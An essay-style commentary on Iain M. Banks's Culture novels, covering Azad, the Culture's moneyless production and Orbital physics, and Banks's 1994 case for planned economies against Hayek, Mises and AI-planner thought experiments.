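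Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, regard the mission as typical of Special Circumstances, which brings down societies it dislikes by "subtle entrapment and cultural sabotage". Heath likens the Culture to the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs every people it meets, and thinks Banks tricks readers into sympathising with it, most obviously in this novel. The comparison fits Azad less well than the Culture's other targets, since the Culture apparently left the ruined empire without absorbing anyone.

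Banks said in interviews that he rejected the sort of bargain that would justify blackmailing one celebrity to end the Empire. Many readers would accept it here, since Gurgeh came home alive after the most absorbing game of his life and the Empire tortured people for amusement. But the benefit is hard to find in the text. Banks wanted the Culture to have statistics on its side, yet the novel gives none for Azad, only a ship's offhand remark that the Empire fell apart, and Horová fairly asks whether the Azadians gained anything from it. The Minds that planned the intervention were not certain of the outcome either. Jacobs observes that they seem to know from the start that they have not worked out Azad's politics, and an old drone friend had warned Gurgeh that such Minds are "gamblers, too, and used to winning".

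The narrator's identity also affects how far a reader can trust the portrait of the Empire. The drone worked for the organisation that set out to destroy Azad, and it admits that where it did not know what happened, "I have not hesitated to make it up". Even Hamin and Nicosar speak only through its account. Nearly everything the novel shows is therefore the testimony of one interested party, though this does not mean that the cruelty is invented.

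### What a hateful opponent can prove

Banks encourages readers to want Gurgeh to win. Wrong Questions' *The Player of Games by Iain M. Banks* (2010) finds a very familiar fantasy at the core of the book, in which an outsider beats the ruling elite at its own game. But the Empire also resembles places those readers know. HILOBROW's *SEMIOPUNK (22)* describes its culture as exploitative, cruel and obsessed with sex and violence, and concludes that it "is, in short, America."

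The portrait of Azad works best as satire when it describes ordinary practices. Wages, military discipline and marrying for support all existed in the Britain of 1988, and the passage on partial ownership makes them look strange by describing them to someone who has never encountered them. An economist could object that a worker who sells his time is not owned, because he can leave, but he can leave only if he can afford to, as everyone in the Culture can. This is a serious argument about money, and it does not depend on the Azadian upper classes being cruel.

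At one party in Azad, the musicians play a flute made from a woman's thighbone, which was removed without anaesthetic. Such details make the Empire easier to hate but add nothing to the case against wages. Azad differs from the Culture in money, rank, religion, breeding policy, the position of the sexes and the status of machines, so readers can't tell from the novel which of these differences produces the cruelty. To test money by itself, Banks would have needed a society with prices and wages but also elections, civil rights and no broadcasts of torture. He came closer to this the following year with the Earth of 1977 in *The State of the Art*.

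## How production and work function without money, in the books of 1987 to 1994

### A diamond for Li

In *The State of the Art*, some of the Contact crew who visit Earth in 1977 grow fond of its customs, and one of them, Li, insists on payment. The ship makes him a flawless cut diamond the size of his fist and tells him it is his. In the passage that Damnjanović quotes, Li soon loses interest and leaves the stone lying around the ship's social areas, where the narrator stubs her toe on it at least twice. He finally has the ship leave it in orbit around Neptune as a joke.

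The diamond the ship paid Li would have made him rich on the planet below, because other people there wanted diamonds, could not make them, and would have given houses or years of work in exchange. On board, he could buy nothing with it, because anybody could ask the ship for another one, and nobody had anything to offer Li that he could not get by asking.

The Culture has a saying that Damnjanović quotes as "Money implies poverty" and finds in two stories, *The State of the Art* and "A Gift from the Culture". Norman quotes it from the second story as "Money is a sign of poverty", and cites an interview with David Smith in which Banks used the same words. Banks explained that money is only a way of rationing things ("Your cheque book is actually a ration book"), so a society with enough of everything to go round doesn't need it.

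In either form, the saying implies that people who use money are short of something, but not that giving up money would end the shortage. Norman at one point takes Banks to mean that a post-scarcity society becomes possible only after money has gone. In the interview, though, Banks puts abundance first, and money disappears because nobody needs it any more.

A harsher version calls money "an inefficient form of rationing". Damien Sullivan, writing as The Low Golden Willow (1997), quoted it as Banks's opinion in *Re: LIT: Culture*, an April 1997 post to the Extropians email list. The list was for people who wanted technology to lengthen life and enlarge human abilities, and many of them were keen on free markets. Sullivan had just read *Consider Phlebas*. The Culture Wiki, a fan site, traces the idea of money as rationing to that novel's appendix, "Reasons: the Culture", so the phrase very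 probably goes back to the first book, in 1987. The appendix is part of the fiction, but Banks also compared money to rationing in his own voice in the interview with Smith, though without the word "inefficient".

Calling money unnecessary where nothing is short is almost a truism, but calling it inefficient means that it works badly even where things are short. Sullivan objected that economists have proved money an efficient form of rationing under ideal circumstances, and added that Earth has no ideal governments to do better than its real markets. The proof he presumably had in mind shows that under perfect competition nobody can gain except at somebody else's expense. This rules out waste, but an allocation can meet this condition while some people starve.

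If anything, the comparison with a ration book makes money look fairer than it is. Britain's ration books entitled everyone to a share, while a cheque book entitles its holder only to what he already has in the bank. Banks made his full case against markets in 1994, on other grounds.

### From raw matter to the front door

The Culture has a chain of machinery in place of money. Banks described most of the links, but he never traced an order through them.

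Production in the Culture starts with energy. Its starships run on the Energy Grid, which in Banks's invented physics lies between our universe and its neighbours. In the 1994 essay, Banks called this cosmology fake and admitted of the Grid, "I have no idea what this is." The Culture Wiki lists stars as another energy source.

Norman treats the Grid as the source of the Culture's abundance, an endless supply of energy that the Culture can turn into matter. He also says that the Culture builds its habitats from this energy alone, without relying on the natural world's finite resources. Banks contradicts this in the essay, where he wrote that even the Culture would rather scoop up matter than create it from nothing, and that it can mine comets, asteroids, dust clouds and brown dwarfs, which are objects too small to burn as stars. Collecting existing matter makes sense, because making one Orbital's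 worth from pure energy would take the Sun's whole output for about thirty thousand years.

An Orbital consists of Plates, slabs of land and water at least a thousand kilometres to a side. The mountains on a Plate are partly hollow and house the manufacturing and maintenance systems, so the surface can look like countryside. Shafts lead down through the base to the factories and to transport lines, which run along the outside of the ring in vacuum, where no air slows the traffic. Even a small village or an isolated house has its own shaft. The Hub runs all of this or helps to run it.

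A citizen reaches the Hub through a terminal, which Norman compares to a very advanced smartphone. The same network gives access to almost everything the Culture knows, except what individual people and Minds hold in their own memories. Presumably the network includes designs for goods, so the Culture has no patents to pay for either.

Sullivan wrote that he had never seen the Culture's distribution system described, and guessed that the Hub or the ship's Mind sends a robot to deliver whatever a person asks for. His guess fits the essay well. A factory under a mountain could make a chair, send it along the outside of the ring and deliver it up the shaft beneath the recipient's house, without a shop, warehouse or bill.

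The factories also need to produce less than a reader from a consumer society might expect. The Culture builds things to last, and an aircraft may be passed down through several generations. New technology still arrives but seldom changes daily life, so people have little reason to replace what they own, and nobody gains from selling them replacements.

The Culture may not have begun this way. According to The Culture Wiki, the technology came after the Culture was founded, and interstellar trade was still worthwhile until then. If so, money would have faded along with the reasons for trading, which matches the order of events in Banks's interview.

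### Who does the dirty work?

Readers of any utopia may suspect that it depends on hidden labour. Banks answered this suspicion in his essay with a rule that any job can go to a machine "well below the level of potential consciousness". A computer that could run a whole factory would astonish a person of 1994, but the Culture's AIs would regard it as a glorified calculator, no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree whose fruit a human later eats.

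The word "potential" makes the rule stricter. The Culture avoids both using conscious machines as drudges and building drudges that might one day become conscious, and it leaves a wide margin. Banks did not explain how to measure that margin, and a society unsure which of its machines could feel would find the rule hard to follow.

Some processes still need intelligent supervision, and Banks thought that humans and machines would both enjoy providing it, because the problems are interesting and the effort is light. He also thought the Culture could adjust the amount of supervision to suit the number of people who want to do it, whereas employers in an ordinary economy look for people to do the work they already have.

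Banks had said that the nearest thing we have to utopias are English novels about comfortable people in Hampstead and those set on university campuses, because their characters don't have to worry about keeping a roof over their heads. In 2010, Roberts pointed out that this comfort depends on the labour of people the novels leave out, and pressed him on what stops the Culture from being the same kind of utopia.

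Banks replied that Hampstead depends on an exploitative economy, but the Culture supplies all its own material needs, so nobody could find the people who support it and shout "Here's your downtrodden masses!" Machines that are "little more than computers" do the dirty work, usually by controlling mindless robots, and these machines cannot suffer or even feel bored. The humans or drones who supervise them do something closer to playing a game than to working.

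Banks can make part of this true simply by declaring that his robots feel nothing. But readers can also check the books for consistency, since one scene of a miserable machine on a production line would contradict him. Critics who dislike the Culture have complained about plenty of other things but have not produced such a scene.

The reply fits the Minds less well, since they are plainly not glorified calculators, and a Hub may work for billions of people. Banks could answer that they find such work easy and pleasant. But he also wrote that other AIs design them to find existence and their own thoughts rewarding, and relying on workers who were designed to enjoy their work is harder to defend than relying on volunteers.

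The other is Zakalwe, whom the Culture hires for what Banks called its "dirty but justified work". So the Culture does have labourers of the kind Roberts asked about, but they fight its covert wars, and its factories could run without them. If Zakalwe had never worked for Special Circumstances, the Culture's citizens would be just as well fed, but less able to tell themselves that they were improving the galaxy. Banks took that need seriously. He compared the Culture at its worst to the lady of the manor who takes bread to the village poor, except that her husband's estate may have made them poor, while the Culture did not cause the poverty of the people it helps.

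### The scholar who wipes tables

In *Use of Weapons*, Banks shows what work looks like when nobody has to do any. Zakalwe, newly arrived in the Culture, talks to a man who is cleaning tables. The man is normally a scholar of alien religions who specialises in the direction believers must face when they pray or bury their dead. He catalogues, compares, makes up theories and argues with colleagues, but he never finishes, because new examples keep turning up and other scholars reopen questions he thought were closed. But "when you clean a table you clean a table," he says, and he can feel that he has achieved something.

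The scene works because the man has chosen the sort of job that people on Earth do for low pay and usually hope to leave. He has no employer to please and no rent to pay, and he can stop whenever he likes. This suggests that menial work is unpleasant partly because people have no choice about it. It does not suggest that enough people would volunteer for every such job, but the Culture doesn't need them to, because machines can do the rest.

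Banks saw a difficulty with this. He wrote in the essay that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless, and that a stable society has to let them feel they contribute something. It is unclear what the scholar has contributed by wiping the table if a robot could have done it just as well. Banks told Roberts much the same about the arts. Nobody in the Culture paints or composes professionally, and people do it for their own satisfaction, knowing at the back of their minds that almost any Mind could do it better.

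The table-wiper seems untroubled by this. But according to the appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, the urge not to feel useless is the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself, which is why it sends Contact out to do good works. Contact's existence is therefore evidence that many of his fellow citizens want more than he does.

### Room for thirty trillion

Housing people on an Orbital requires building the Orbital itself, and the essay contains enough figures to calculate how much matter that takes. Banks put the Earth's mass at 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms and its 1994 population at six billion.

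| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full Orbitals needed for the whole Culture | 30 trillion people ÷ 50 billion | 600 |
| Share of one Earth's mass | 600 ÷ 1,500 | two-fifths |
| Mass of one Orbital | 6 × 10²⁴ kg ÷ 1,500 | 4 × 10²¹ kg |
| Matter per resident of a full Orbital | 4 × 10²¹ kg ÷ 50 billion | 80 million tonnes |
| Matter per resident of the Earth in 1994 | 6 × 10²⁴ kg ÷ 6 billion | 1 trillion tonnes |

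A planet therefore uses about 12,500 times as much matter per person as an Orbital does, because nearly all of a planet's matter lies unused beneath its inhabitants. Crowding doesn't explain the difference, since fifty billion people on twenty times the Earth's surface live at the same density as 2.5 billion people on Earth. Banks wrote that the Culture would consider the Earth of 1994 too crowded by a factor of about two.

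In practice the Culture is spread even more thinly. The faction that broke away over the Idiran War was a minority and has hundreds of Orbitals, so the Culture as a whole must have far more than the 600 it strictly needs. Banks estimates that a solar system's debris would make at least one Orbital, and this is true of ours. The asteroid belt contains only a little over half the necessary mass, but the comets and icy bodies beyond Neptune would easily supply the rest.

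If the Culture can give its citizens this much living space, it should be able to supply smaller goods too. At 80 million tonnes per person, living space is by far the heaviest thing a citizen consumes, and the furniture, clothes and aircraft used over a long life weigh almost nothing in comparison. So for material goods in general, a shortage of matter is not a serious objection to Banks's economy.

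An Orbital's mass, spread over the inner surface of the ring, comes to about 400 tonnes per square metre, the weight of a layer of ordinary rock some 150 metres thick. The builders must make the ground, mountains, seas and 500-kilometre-high retaining walls from that material. The ring turns at about 116 kilometres a second, and a steel ring would need to be more than ten thousand times stronger than any steel yet made to hold together at that speed. Banks acknowledged that the strength of atomic bonds might well make Orbitals impossible, and defended them chiefly as an elegant idea.

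The calculations also depend on having plenty of energy to gather the comets, melt and shape them, and set the finished ring spinning. The Grid supplies so much energy that the Culture would not miss the amount used. Without the Grid or something like it, the matter would still be there, but citizens would have to compete for the energy to move it, and a price for energy could bring back prices for everything else.

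### A mole of widgets

Sullivan wrote that anyone in the Culture can have whatever they reasonably need. He tested the system by imagining an absurd order, for a mole of widgets. A mole is the unit chemists use to count atoms, equal to about a six followed by twenty-three zeros.

If each widget weighed ten grams, the order would use as much matter as one and a half Orbitals, enough to house 75 billion people. Sullivan first thought that nobody would ask for so many, since everyone in the Culture is supposed to be sane. If somebody did, he presumed that the local Mind would refuse. But he expected it to give the customer a ship without an AI and some factory equipment, so that the customer could go and make the widgets from unclaimed junk. If the widgets turned out to be warships with enslaved minds, somebody might stop the customer in self-defence.

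This was guesswork, but parts of it match the essay. Banks wrote that a determined megalomaniac can have his own starship, though obviously not one controlled by an AI, and that most people consider this wasteful. Contact will follow him if he tries to set himself up as a god on some backward planet. Banks also wrote that the only limits on the Culture's economy are "imagination, philosophy (and manners)" and an ideal of elegance that wastes as little as possible. So the Mind that turned down the widgets would be telling the customer that his request was silly or rude, and would not need to claim a shortage.

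Sullivan's version would still be rationing. With prices, the customer would discover for himself that he could not afford a mole of widgets, whereas here a Mind decides for him. Abundance makes refusals rare, but the Mind can still refuse. A person would have to want things on the scale of planets before his requests interfered with anyone else's. If every one of the thirty trillion citizens asked for a private starship of a million tonnes, about the weight of ten large aircraft carriers, the whole fleet would take half of one per cent of the Earth's mass.

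Sullivan was answering another subscriber, Guru George, who thought a socialist society could never have reached the Culture's level of technology because only capitalism tests whether inventions are useful. Sullivan granted that competition for scarce resources gives people a reason to improve things. But he replied that the Culture forbids almost nothing, least of all experiments, and that its people would keep inventing to avoid boredom. So would the Minds, he argued, because they are curious by design and have a fetish for efficiency.

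In any case, he did not think the Culture was socialist. He argued that money could exist there, but its purpose is to make trade easier, and the Culture has too little regular trade to support it. He called it a slowly growing frontier economy, in which "stuff gets grabbed and turned into things."

The description fits the comets and brown dwarfs, which nobody owns and anybody may use, better than it fits the equipment. A settler on the American frontier might get his land for nothing, but he still had to buy a plough, seed and an ox, often on credit. The man who wants widgets gets his ship and factory from a habitat for nothing, and the habitat takes no share of what he makes. Socialists have traditionally wanted people to hold the means of production in common, and the Culture comes close to that, even if nobody there calls it ownership.

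Sullivan came nearer to this view the next day, when he described the Culture as "an anarchy of socialisms". Each ship or habitat is socialist ("or dictatorial") inside, while relations between them are anarchic. He was following Banks, who had summed up life in space as "socialism within, anarchy without". Sullivan gave two practical reasons for this. Property that can fly away is hard to subject to a property tax, and people who share a ship constantly affect one another, if only by breathing the same air, in ways that a local market would struggle to price.

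He also doubted that a little money would do any harm, for instance to settle who gets the steak and who gets the shrimp. In the Culture it would more likely have no effect, just as Li's diamond had none, because the ship can make as much of both as people want to eat. Money would be useful only for things that nobody can make more of, and Banks did not build a plot around one of those until *Look to Windward*.

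Sullivan worried more about how such a society would share out raw resources and control its own spread. He was right to worry, because steady growth eventually exceeds any supply. If the Culture's population doubled every four centuries, it would need more than one Earth's mass of full Orbitals in little over five hundred years. Banks's answer was a convention that each person gives birth to one child. Since anyone can become female for a while, this roughly replaces the population instead of halving it. In practice the population grows slowly, and the Culture keeps pace by adding Plates to its unfinished Orbitals, two at a time.

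## The 1994 argument that markets are blind and planning can aim

The Culture can do without money because it has enough of everything, but that reason doesn't apply where goods are scarce. In the economics passage of his 1994 essay, Banks made the bolder claim that even in such places, including Earth, planning could produce more than the market and be "more morally desirable". He admitted that this conviction seemed "profoundly unfashionable". The Soviet Union had collapsed less than three years earlier, and Russia was privatising its factories.

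### Evolution in action

The passage is under five hundred words long, and its argument goes roughly like this:

1. The market is evolution in action. It tries everything and keeps what works.
2. Evolution cannot look ahead, and neither can a market.
3. A market also cannot tell idle matter from suffering people.
4. That might be acceptable if it never treated a conscious being purely as a resource, but it does.
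5. Any amendment drastic enough to cure this would probably cripple the efficiency that is the market's best selling point.
6. Intelligence can look ahead, set distant goals and work towards them.
7. So a planned economy can produce more than a market and be morally better, provided that the mass of its citizens help to choose the goals and to design and carry out the plans.

Banks's phrase for idle matter is "simple non-use of matter resulting from processal superfluity", meaning matter left over because the process has no use for it. A warehouse full of unsold bricks is an example. An unemployed bricklayer has much the same place in a market, as something on offer that nobody is buying, but unlike the bricks, the bricklayer can go hungry.

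Banks called the market "perversely innocent" because a mechanism cannot intend anything. He kept the word "evil" for the human habit of ranking the market above every other moral and political value. His conclusions about productivity and morality need separate support, since a blind market might still produce more than a planned economy, and a very productive plan might serve horrible ends.

In the essay, Banks wrote that machine sentience may soon duplicate what took evolution billions of years, and that people will likewise give up "the grossly targeted vagaries of the market" for planning. He was comparing the market to evolution, and planning to machine intelligence. Calling the market a primitive form of planning or a crude artificial intelligence is a paraphrase that sharpens his comparison. The word "crude" is his, but neither phrase is in the essay, and he does not seem to have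 used them elsewhere.

The paraphrase would also weaken Banks's case. If the market were a crude planner, better data might make it a good one, whereas evolution does not plan at all. The economists Bowles, Kirman and Sethi have come closer to the paraphrase than Banks did. According to Fernández Salguero's *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), they read the market process described by Friedrich Hayek, the best-known critic of planning, as an algorithm.

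### One dose of medicine

Suppose a pharmacist has one dose of a medicine and two customers. A rich woman is healthy but wants a spare, and will pay £1,000. A poor man will die without the medicine and has £50. The pharmacist sells it to the woman, and the man dies.

Economists would call this sale efficient, or Pareto efficient, after Vilfredo Pareto, because nobody can now gain unless somebody else loses. The woman would not sell the dose for less than £1,000 and the man cannot pay that, so no trade between them would leave both better off. Taking the dose from her would save his life, but she would lose her spare.

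Giving the dose to the man instead would also have been efficient, because he would not have sold it at any price. Both outcomes pass the test, which provides no reason to prefer the one in which everybody lives. Parson (2020), in *Max*, a thought experiment about an economy run by AI, points out that the usual case for markets avoids comparing one person's welfare with another's, and so provides no basis for judging distribution. Another common measure, which adds up what people are willing to pay, ranks the sale higher because £1,000 is more than £50.

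Banks was right on an important point, because the man's need affected the market only through his offer of £50, which would have had the same effect if he too had wanted a spare. But a planner would not necessarily save him. A planner who cared more about soldiers than about pensioners might send the dose to a barracks, and the Soviet Union kept special clinics for its officials. Planning makes it possible to give medicine to whoever needs it most, but the planners must also want to do that.

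A defender of markets can also reply that the man's trouble is poverty, and that a government can give him money without planning the economy. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) lists redistribution to the poor, along with supporting education and reducing pollution, among several ways governments can put "a thumb on the scale". This works well for anything factories can make more of, because manufacturers have a reason to produce more doses when poor patients can pay for them. It works less well for the last dose, because the rich woman can raise her bid, and then only a rule that doesn't depend on money will save the man. Britain's National Health Service has had rules of that kind since 1948. It buys medicines from private companies and gives them out mainly according to need.

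Banks anticipated this reply and dismissed it in half a sentence, saying without evidence that sufficiently drastic amendments would be liable to cripple the market's efficiency. This is the weakest step in his argument, because in 1994 the countries of Western Europe taxed heavily, redistributed a great deal and were among the richest in the world. His moral premise supports correcting markets at least as well as it supports replacing them. But whoever corrects a market has to use moral judgement from outside it, and Banks's point was that the market has none of its own.

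### Shining and lasing

Banks's case that planning is the more productive system depends on an image of light. Given the same amount of raw invention, he wrote, "the market merely shines (and the feudal gutters)", while "the planned lases". A candle gutters when it burns low and unsteadily, and to lase is to emit light as a laser does.

Banks claimed that planning has the same advantage over markets that a laser has over an ordinary lamp. The atoms in a lamp give off light independently, in every direction, at many wavelengths and out of step. In a laser, light that passes an energised atom makes it give off more light of the same wavelength, in the same direction and in step, so the beam stays narrow. A one-milliwatt laser pointer puts more than sixty times as much energy on a coin ten metres away as a bare 60-watt bulb does, although the bulb gives off sixty thousand times as much in all.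 In Banks's argument, planning need not make people more inventive, because it directs the inventiveness they already have towards goals they have agreed on.

The campaign against smallpox is a real example. The World Health Organization stepped it up in 1967, and within about ten years the disease had stopped spreading naturally. Vaccine sales alone would hardly have achieved that, because the last few cases were in places where people could pay very little. But everyone knew the goal and had a vaccine that worked. Planning is less useful when people don't yet know what to aim for, just as a laser is less useful than a lamp for finding keys dropped in a dark room.

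Banks partly conceded this. He said that any sensible plan would leave room for "serendipity and chance", and that deciding how much room would be one of the most important choices in a democratic economy. He did not suggest how to decide it. He ended the passage by saying that practice "will outshine theory".

### Costs, prices and half-empty lorries

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that even planners with excellent goals could not work out what anything cost. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarises him as arguing that genuine market prices for capital goods, such as machines and factories, cannot form unless people privately own them, and that without those prices a planner cannot allocate the goods efficiently.

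A planner who wants to prevent the death in the pharmacy by making a thousand more doses might have two methods to choose from. One uses a lot of steel and little labour, while the other uses platinum and skilled chemists. The planner may know every quantity exactly and still not know which method leaves more for hospitals and houses, because tonnes of steel and hours of chemistry have no common unit. Prices supply an imperfect one, since the rich woman's wish for a spare helps to set them, but they allow a factory manager to compare the two methods in an afternoon.

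Mises mocked utopians who didn't explain how their economies would work. Econlib's *Socialist Fantasies* quotes him as saying that in their imaginary lands "roast pigeons will in some way fly into the mouths of the comrades". Banks did at least describe the machinery that would supply goods in the Culture, but his case for planning on Earth never mentions how planners would compare costs.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and a socialist, replied to Mises in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. They would raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up, much as a market does. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek granted that if planners had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But he argued that they could never have it, because it is scattered among millions of people and much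 of it goes out of date within hours. Examples include knowing that a lorry is coming back half empty, or that some surplus stock would cover a shortage. In a 2023 Khaleej Times column, *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes Hayek's view that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics".

Prices let people act on knowledge they do not have. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin fails or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and users all over the world economise on it without needing to know why. This answers the charge of blindness fairly directly. A market takes no account of how badly the man needs his medicine, but it brings together facts about scarcity that no ministry has. Banks's essay does not discuss Hayek's argument, although it was probably the most famous one against planning when he wrote.

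The argument against planning, however, depends on the planners' ignorance, and the Minds are much less ignorant than a ministry. From Arse to Elbow's *Hayek's Ignorance* (2016) cites a passage in *The Constitution of Liberty* where Hayek concedes that if there were "omniscient men", there would be little case for liberty. Minds are not omniscient, but they come closer than anyone Hayek was considering. Damien Sullivan, posting as The Low Golden Willow, judged from the number of components in the Mind in *Consider Phlebas* that a single Mind could outthink the population of Earth.

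A recent theorem suggests that even a Mind would have limits. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) contains a proof that economic calculation is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm on a physical device can work out, for every possible economy and every policy goal, whether some allocation would achieve the goal. The theorem applies to a Mind because a Mind is a machine, though it would not apply to an omniscient deity. It is a limited objection to planning, because a planner needs to manage only one economy and can settle for a good answer. A market is also a physical process, so it presumably cannot solve the undecidable cases either.

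### Kevin Marks and the many planners

In *Iain M Banks knows best* (2002), a post on the blog Epeus' epigone, the software engineer Kevin Marks quotes most of the passage and says that Banks "commits a classic error very lucidly". Marks argues that a market is full of intelligent planning, which all the individuals in it do in parallel. He says some of their plans work out better than others, and he thinks this is clearly preferable to making everybody agree on one plan and stick to it.

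This is a good objection to the comparison with evolution. Mutations happen by accident, but a drug company may spend ten years and a fortune on a medicine because its managers expect people to need it. Banks could reply that he was describing the system rather than the people in it, since the man in the pharmacy died even though everyone had planned sensibly and nobody intended his death.

Marks's planners also start with unequal means. Very Public Sociologist's *Iain Banks on Life after Capitalism* (2013), a socialist blog post, reprinted Banks's argument on the day he died. Boffy, a commenter sceptical about planning, conceded that in a market "very rich people get a bigger vote". Another commenter, Jim Jepps, thought that the richest people already plan the major decisions, sometimes against one another and sometimes together. Big companies support his view to some extent, since they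 work internally by instructions rather than prices. Parson describes them as islands of planning inside market systems. Markets and planned economies both contain plans, but they differ in how many there are, whose goals the plans serve and who suffers when one fails.

Marks also argued that people cannot plan innovation collectively because they do not know what form it will take. *The Culture and the benefit of mutation in free market economics* (2011) uses Banks's own comparison against him on this point. If markets resemble evolution, mutations have value, and an economy focused on a few goals may leave the useful ones without resources. Its example is Facebook, which appeared unexpectedly and filled a need that hardly anyone had recognised. Even a brilliant planner might not have picked it out from other ideas, or had resources left for it.

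The Culture has a convincing answer to this, but it has little to do with planning. Someone there with an odd idea can try it without persuading a bank or a committee. Banks attributed a "try-everything-and-see-what-works approach" to the market, but the Culture follows it more thoroughly than any market could, because nobody there loses a livelihood when an experiment fails.

Marks's angriest point was that treating people as resources "is exactly what centrally planned economies do". He recommended that Banks read *The Gulag Archipelago*, Alexander Solzhenitsyn's history of the Soviet labour camps. Banks's later remarks about the camps suggest that he already knew this history. His safeguard against such camps was the condition that citizens must take part. Marks quoted this condition but did not answer it.

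### A planner called Max

Lange returned to the debate in an essay published in 1967, after his death, and said that computers had made the planner's problem easy. Parson asked what would still go wrong if that were true. He imagined an AI planner called Max with unlimited computing power but kept scarcity, noting that "this is not Iain Banks's Culture". Max therefore has to plan under scarcity, which is the problem Banks's argument was about.

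In the simplest version, Max tells every firm what supplies it will receive and what it must produce. All the quantities match, but the system still works badly because human managers can cut quality, skim off supplies or mistreat their workers without Max finding out, and more computing power does not make them honest. Parson then has Max set prices and let firms organise themselves. This removes much of the temptation, but Max now needs all the information a market would have generated, and uses it mostly to arrive at the prices the market would have reached. Parson compares Max to the character in a Borges story who independently writes *Don Quixote*.

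Parson prefers a third version. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, and Max adds a tax or a subsidy to reflect the harm or benefit to everyone else. Economists call these taxes and subsidies Pigovian, after Arthur Pigou. Max could also charge poor buyers less to reduce inequality. In the pharmacy, he could tax the spare and subsidise the cure until the pharmacist earned more by saving the man's life.

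This supports about half of Banks's conviction. An intelligence with goals of its own can improve on a market, but in Parson's account it does so best by keeping the market and using its prices. The Culture could perhaps manage without prices, because Parson's managers cheat out of self-interest and the computers that run the Culture's factories are too simple to want anything.

Max also needs a definition of improvement. Parson thinks voters could provide one by setting about four numbers for how much weight to give equality, the future, avoiding risk, and things other than consumption, such as a clean environment. A legislature or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could set them. He worries that anyone who managed to skew Max's goals even slightly would gain unprecedented power, and that Max could end up pricing people's religious beliefs or bad moods.

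Newer work bears on Hayek's half of the problem. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, writing in 2025, argue that AI can turn local know-how into data that a head office can copy. They model a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two branches of a café chain. Let λ be the factor by which central direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of that value the manager could realise without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to create more value if

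λ > 1 + 3α.

If the managers could realise half the value alone, coordination would have to multiply that value by more than two and a half to meet this condition. If the branches depend on knowledge that only the local managers can hold, it is better for the managers to own the cafés, as Hayek would have expected. Once AI makes that knowledge transferable, it can again be better for headquarters to own them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that political power may become centralised along with ownership. Their model is about who should own what within a business, so it weakens Hayek's objection without showing that anyone could run a whole economy this way.

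In 2026 Fernández Salguero compared a planner with a market in simulated economies of 150 industries. The planner's average loss was 0.10 and the market's was 0.31, where lower is better. He gives good reasons not to read much into this result. The planner could use the table of which industries supply which, while the market's firms could not. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of the industries had no firms. The model also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so it assumed that the planner was kind, as a novel can.

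### "Beyond even that"

Banks predicted that people will one day abandon the market for the plan, then immediately wrote that the Culture "has gone beyond even that", so he did not offer the Culture as an example of planning. The blog Economic Science Fiction is therefore slightly wrong to say that the essay outlines the Culture's "democratically planned economy", since the essay recommends democratic planning for Earth.

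Abundance would settle the pharmacy case without any economic theory, because a Hub would make two doses. In *Algorithmic Central Planning*, Palka (2020) asks whether freedom from want is worth more than freedom of economic choice. Culture citizens never have to decide, since they have both. But this makes the Culture poor evidence for Banks's conviction about planned economies. It has no serious shortages that a plan could handle better than a market, so a reader can find the Culture fully believable and still think Hayek was right about Earth.

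The condition Banks attached to planning is harder to reconcile with the Culture. He wrote that the planned economies of our world had always lacked "the continual, intimate and decisive participation of the mass of the citizenry", both in choosing goals and in designing and carrying out the plans. In the Culture, people vote on any issue that any of them raises. A Hub or some other machine then usually carries out the decision and monitors the result, with humans acting "more as liaison officers" than as executives. The Hub also normally controls the building of new Plates. So the citizens may choose the goals, but machines do most of the implementing and probably much of the design. Alan Jacobs, in The New Atlantis, says flatly that the Minds govern the Culture's worlds.

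Minds are citizens too, so Banks could answer that when they plan, citizens are planning. But a few Minds are not the mass of the citizenry. He could also say that his condition applies only to planned economies, and that the Culture no longer has one. But somebody still decides where the next Plate goes, and the reasons for involving ordinary people remain when goods are plentiful.

A planned economy needs participation so that planners learn what people want and don't use their position to serve themselves. The Minds can probably learn what people want better than planners could through any election. Boffy described a traffic-calming scheme that residents planned very democratically, then began to complain about almost as soon as it was in place. He also noted that people say nurses should earn more than footballers, then object to higher taxes and spend £1,000 on a season ticket. A Hub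 that handles everyone's calls, journeys and requests would have a fair idea of what they actually like.

It is harder to see who checks the Hub. Another commenter on A Very Public Sociologist, Chris, recalled a council that had to make cuts and asked residents for their spending priorities. Many said roads, which were falling apart, and the council, which had written the questions, used their answers to justify cutting cultural services it had never asked about. Parson feared that some human faction would capture his planner, whereas the Culture's citizens depend on planners who have opinions of their own and understand every question better than the voters do. Sullivan noticed the difficulty in 1997, when he wrote that if the Minds ran the Culture ("or admitted being run", he added in brackets), it might be able to claim an ideal government.

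## Order without law: manners, monitoring and slap-drones

The Culture's factories have no cheating managers like those who troubled Parson's planner, but its citizens can still lie to, hit and occasionally kill one another. In his 1994 essay Banks wrote that the Culture "doesn't actually have laws", only agreed forms of behaviour. It has no courts or prisons either, and relies on a series of informal pressures and, if they fail, on a machine that uses force.

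### Few reasons to steal

In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh tells the Azadian official Hamin that the Culture has no written laws and almost no crime, because people have very few motives left for it. There is only the occasional "crime of passion", as Hamin calls it. The essay makes the same point about property crime, since nothing material is scarce and "the only real value is sentimental value". A thief could still take someone's letters from a dead friend, but nobody would buy them.

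Gurgeh is defending his home to a foreigner, so his claim needs some checking. Boris the Brave's *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025) recommends doubting Culture people's claims about their society unless events in the books confirm them. Events only partly confirm this one. Gurgeh himself had cheated for a triumph that nobody else had ever had, and abundance cannot give everyone a unique triumph.

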